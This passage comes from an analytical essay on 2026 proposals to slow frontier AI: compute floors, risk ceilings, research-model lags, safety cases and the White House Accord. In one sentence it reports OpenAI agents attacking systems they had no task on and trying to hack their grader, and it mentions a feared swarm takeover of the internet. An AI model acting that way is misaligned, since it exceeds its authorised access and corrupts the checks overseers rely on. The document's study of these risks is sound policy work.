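The rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 2.4 times as high as otherwise. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs rather than retaliation, since two reckless players will seem to copy each other. In a separate analysis that allowed for such differences, the estimated effect was less than half as large as in the comparable main analysis and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

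The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). The effect wasn't significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.11). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

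So these players responded somewhat to their rival's behaviour, weakly to the level of risk, and perhaps to their position in the race. Company leaders may behave differently, because they have much more at stake and can talk to each other. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. To measure that, researchers could have some people play alone and win the same bonus by reaching a fixed number of steps. If a lower risk of a setback led people with rivals to choose Unsafe much more often, but hardly changed how people played alone, that would be direct evidence of race intensification.

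## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

A company that wants to slow down may be afraid to while its rivals keep going. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described this problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

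The statement is about race intensification, but a request for tools doesn't close that route or any other. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI added a comment that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse. Over the next four months, other people proposed specific rules, which differ widely in which routes they would close.

### Amodei's first plan

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer. The other was the security incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

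The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

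Embedded evaluators, like other outside audits, can prevent risk offsetting only when it comes from a mistaken belief about safety. The other two steps address racing, and the evaluators would help with that too by checking that companies keep their promises.

Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on alignment research. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Christiano's concession that much of RLHF's head start was wasted fits this view. But a productive year of alignment research would also yield many results that developers could reuse, sell or treat as a reason to go faster. The limit on speed therefore has to stay in place while researchers produce those results.

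### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure that its internal controls work, hire an independent auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

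The Accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan finds that it would not slow the race in the model of three competing labs, because each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. The audits could still lead companies to put more effort into safety. To see what that would achieve, Gan gives every lab a larger share of computing power for safety research and lets the labs choose their own speed:

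| Computing power for safety | Racing labs' capability research | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

In Gan's model, more safety work lowers the risk even though it makes the labs race harder. Gan's formulas imply that a 25% safety share would have cut the risk to about 46% if the labs had kept capability research at half of their computing power. The labs speed up instead, which cancels roughly a quarter of that reduction. The model may overstate how real companies would respond, because its labs don't need revenue. Labs that use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for capability research have none left to serve customers.

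All four routes stay open under the Accord, and a successful audit might even add product value.

### Four options from the AI Futures Project

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, had already published a list of binding rules in August for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan uses. They had spent less than a week on the list and called it tentative. They suggest introducing the rules roughly in order, from the simplest to the most demanding, but using only one of the middle two:

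1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Compute floors, such as at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. For example, a model could help to build its successors only once nine months had passed since its training ended.
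4. A cap on risk, such as 1% existential risk per company per month, as judged by independent assessors.

The table shows what each rule would do to the four routes if companies obeyed it.

| Rule | Direct reuse | Product value | Risk offsetting | Race intensification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Postponed | Postponed | Closed for development, open for wider use | Closed among the companies covered |
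| Compute floors | Open | Open | Closed for development, open for wider use | Mostly closed |
| Lag on research models | Open | Open | Closed for development, open for wider use | Partly closed |
| Risk cap | Closed while the cap binds | Mostly closed while the cap binds | Open by design | Closed while the cap binds |

A pause only postpones direct reuse and product value, because companies can accumulate ideas and chips during it. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, it will have four times as much after a one-year pause as it had before.

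The example floors leave 5% of computing power for capability research. A safety result that makes this research more efficient still speeds it up. So does a product that sells well, because the limit is a percentage. If a company uses the revenue to double its computing power, it can do twice as much capability research. Lifland and colleagues would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the floors, which could cancel both effects if the government reacted quickly enough.

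The nine-month lag starts when training ends, so a company can't end it sooner by finishing its safeguards early. This is an advantage over a waiting period that starts when the safeguards are ready.

None of the first three rules stops a developer with a better safeguard from releasing a finished model sooner or to more people. The floors might even encourage this, because the developer has to use 70% of its computing power for customers.

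### Fixing the dates or fixing the danger

The last row of the table is almost the reverse of the row for compute floors. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why with a model of a single lab during the takeoff period. Safety research builds up knowledge, which reduces the danger of every later model. In simplified notation, the hazard per month is (h + jv)/R, where

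- h is the danger per month of running the current model;
- v is the speed at which capability grows;
- j is the danger that each unit of new capability adds;
- R is the factor by which safety knowledge has reduced the danger, so R = 2 means half the danger.

If a rule fixes the lab's compute shares, the lab's speed depends on how productive its models are at research and how much compute goes into capability research, not on R. Better safety research therefore lowers the risk without changing any of the dates.

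A risk ceiling, which caps the hazard at some level c, works the other way round. When the ceiling binds, the lab develops at the highest speed allowed, so (h + jv)/R = c, which gives

v = (cR − h)/j.

Because the ceiling already limits the speed of AI development, computing power and research productivity no longer affect it. Only more safety knowledge can raise the speed, so a cheaper training method, a richer customer or a faster rival makes no difference.

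As an invented example, suppose c is 0.05, h is 0.5 and j is 10. If safety knowledge has cut the danger 16-fold (R = 16), the lab may advance by 0.03 units of capability a month. If a breakthrough then halves the remaining danger, R rises to 32 and the permitted speed rises to 0.11, nearly four times as fast. The hazard is 5% a month both before and after the breakthrough, so the regulator has required complete risk offsetting.

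A ceiling offsets the whole safety gain within each month, but total risk can still fall because a faster lab spends fewer months at the ceiling. At a monthly hazard of 0.05, the chance of catastrophe is 63% over twenty months (1 − e^(−1)) and 39% over ten.

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, which is close to the AI Futures Project's example. At that level the ceiling delays development by at most a year if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The table compares this with floors that hold capability research at 7.7% of computing power and safety research at 25%:

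| Productivity of safety research (1 = scenario) | Longest delay under the ceiling | Longest delay under the floors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 25 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |

Under the ceiling, doubling the productivity of safety research from half the scenario's level to its full level makes takeoff end 13 months sooner. Under the floors, Gan's formulas imply that the same doubling would leave the end of takeoff at month 30 but lower the chance of catastrophe from roughly 62% to 16%.

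The floors can't respond if safety research fails. A slower lab spends more months with each dangerous model, so if it learns nothing in that time, the delay only adds risk. Gan finds that in that case, floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

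Gan also tested each rule in ten versions of the model that make different assumptions about how safety research works. The floors lowered the chance of catastrophe in all of them, by 15 to 71 points. The ceiling's effect ranged from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24, and the lag's from lowering it by 36 points to raising it by 12. Both the ceiling and the lag do badly in some versions because they slow the lab only once the AI models have become dangerous.

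### How much safety work a ceiling needs

Regulators might want to promise a limit on danger, and also a limit on delay so that a foreign rival doesn't pull ahead. Gan works out when they can promise both.

If the lab had no safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff period would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from running alone. (A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability.) That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times (log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8). Each halving would take 2.9 months if the lab put all its computing power into safety research, so it would need at least 17.2 months of safety work, whatever order it did things in.

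At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The lab therefore has at most 30 months. The safety work alone takes 17.2 months at the productivity the scenario assumes. If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the lab could not keep both promises under any rule. To fit the safety work into 30 months, productivity must be at least 57% of the scenario's value (17.2/30). The real minimum is higher, because a lab that devotes all its resources to safety never develops the model.

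Gan then looks for a policy that keeps both promises. Under the resulting policy, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, without advancing capabilities. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can follow the original full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed.

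The comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% figure assumes more productive safety research than the 8% figure does. At the lower productivity, the risk at full speed is about 88% under Gan's formulas. If safety research turns out to be as productive as the scenario assumes, the risk under the policy falls to 2%, and the lab finishes no earlier. A regulator can therefore keep risk below a ceiling without letting safety research speed up development, by fixing the schedule in advance and leaving a margin.

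This margin would leave customers with no service for 30 months. Gan estimates the loss at only 13% of the value of five years of service, because most of that value comes late, when computing power is far greater. But a company with no customers would struggle to pay for the growth in computing power that the model assumes. A policy with 7.5 months of initial safety work loses 4.1% of the five-year value and also leaves a risk of 8%, but it works only if safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes.

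All these figures rest on judgments rather than measurements. Besides the 18 months and the 75%, Gan took an estimate from the AI Futures Project that strict safety assessments would cut the risk to 40%. To calculate the productivity of safety research from this estimate, Gan assumed that the assessments were equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The results also depend on early research still protecting much stronger models. If half of the knowledge is lost by then, the policy would work only if safety research were more productive than the scenario assumes.

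The ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. If three companies each impose a risk of 1% a month, together they have about a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. That is more than the 10% or 20% that Redwood Research doubted a government would knowingly accept.

### What counts as safety compute?

Compute floors reserve computing power for safety, and they work only if that computing power doesn't also produce stronger models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines what happens when it does.

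Lifland and colleagues first consider whether the computing power for extra safety research should come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, capability research continues as before and every model arrives on its original date. With a modest limit on how much service customers lose, a rule that schedules most of the safety work early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any model. If the computing power comes from capability research, progress slows, and both safety researchers and the public get more time. Guaranteeing safety research a minimum amount of computing power therefore needn't slow AI by itself, which is why Lifland and colleagues pair it with a minimum for customers.

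Gan then supposes that a regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing how safety research works. He compares the chance of catastrophe under the regulator's rule with the chance under the best rule for someone who knew. In ten versions of the model where safety research does nothing for capabilities, the two differ by at most 0.28 percentage points. The regulator might be badly wrong about how productive safety research is and still choose nearly the right shares.

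When safety research also advances capabilities, the loss rises to 5.9 points under Gan's main assumptions, and to between 7.2 and 10.7 points when Gan varies them. It rises because, with direct reuse, a given share of computing power causes less delay and less harm to customers than expected, so the regulator could have required more safety research within the same limits. Learning whether reuse was happening would eliminate the whole 5.9-point loss, but learning whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it.

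Someone therefore has to decide which work counts as safety research. Lifland and colleagues try to avoid this decision by having auditors enforce publication. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute, so it would gain little by hiding capability research there, and outsiders would notice serious cheating. Direct reuse would continue, but it would no longer give the company a private advantage because every competitor could read the results. Gan's finding that complete openness slows a race doesn't apply here, since companies could still keep the findings from their ordinary capability research secret.

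In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a later proposal for the same group, Larsen and Dean (2026) address the question directly. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, classify the jobs using both AI and human judgement, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checks them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for other research. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year the period in which AI rapidly improves itself.

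Their definition of capability work covers anything that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They admit there is no crisp definition and many cases are unclear. Work on RLHF would almost certainly have counted as capability research. The study of induction heads probably wouldn't have, because nobody had yet used it to design a new kind of model when the experiments ran. A log of what each job was for can't show what other people will later do with the results.

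A strict definition would also give companies a reason to give up safety research that has any effect on capabilities, and the earlier estimates in the argument over RLHF suggest that avoiding all such topics would do more harm than good. A loose definition would let a company relabel its product research as safety research. Each company would prefer the loose definition, so an outside auditor should decide what counts.

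Companies don't yet keep the records this would require. According to Gan, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing goes to safety is based on rough labels from a single week, and the company plans its computing power as one pool rather than by type of work.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince independent auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if it can't. Assessors might enforce a risk ceiling this way in practice. It affects the four routes in the same way as a risk ceiling, because a company that can make a better case can go faster.

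In August, the AI Futures Project described a well-run version of this system as its best guess at the ideal. By November, one of its writers was arguing that the system should not be used yet. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes two main objections.

One argument for slowing down now is that thieves could steal a company's methods and use them carelessly, even if the company itself never released anything unsafe. Waiting until a model is nearly too dangerous also leaves little room for error. Other companies and countries have little reason to trust a promise to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now makes a sacrifice they can see.

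The other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show that a sufficiently capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects this to become a kind of safetywashing, in which companies continue as before but with the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others.

This second objection suggests a particularly bad form of risk offsetting, like passing a regulator's test without making the system any safer. The developer releases the system earlier even though there is no safety gain to offset the added risk.

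Westover would rather have simple limits immediately, such as a six-month lag on the models used for AI research, or a cap on research computing at zero or 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Companies would meanwhile improve their security and work on safety "in ways that don't improve capabilities too much". That condition is aimed at direct reuse, and it has the same definition problem as the compute floors.

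There is a good reply on behalf of safety cases, part of which comes from the August proposal. A limit on assessed risk rewards a company for choosing a method that is safer but ten times less efficient. A cap on computing power gives no such reward, because it treats careful and careless companies alike. A limit on risk also allows progress where the evidence of safety is strong, and the resulting models could help with safety research. Westover accepts that risk assessments should influence how fast AI develops, but objects to making everything depend on them before anyone knows how to do them well. Requiring safety cases in addition to a fixed lag would meet much of this objection, because a company could not shorten the lag by getting a weak safety case past the auditors.

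### Amodei's second plan

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the September plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing more generally. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also explains the "race to the top" more fully. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which is the race intensification that critics accuse Anthropic of.

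Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. This works like the AI Futures Project's lag but is much shorter. Safety results could not shorten the wait, but safety research could still speed up AI through direct reuse and product value. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Deciding which models to block would require the same difficult judgements as safety cases, and better safety work would again allow faster development.

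Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the assessments, audits and evaluators but thinks the plan is far too weak. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the same milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks if the policy stayed in place throughout takeoff. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would gain only 2 or 3 days.

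Amodei and Lifland disagree more fundamentally about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the right choices can make it very small. Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

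In Gan's model, who is right depends on how productive safety research is, but the model can't determine that productivity. If the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a year's delay is enough to lower the risk from 75% to a few per cent. At half that productivity, no rule can keep the danger below the ceiling within the year a rival would need to catch up.

Amodei argues that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also considers a pause a blunder, because development might resume later in worse conditions. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing but complains that "no one knows what that means", and worries that policymakers will adopt a flawed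 version if no good one is ready when they want it.

Others think that fear of China is a weaker reason for speed than it seems. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, rather than a lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly acts as extra researchers, so the United States could slow down for a while and still move faster later. Parrack considers ways this could fail, such as export controls on chips breaking down, or China pooling its computing power when American companies can't. Lifland and colleagues add that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods. If so, a one-year delay in the United States would shrink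 its lead by less than a year.
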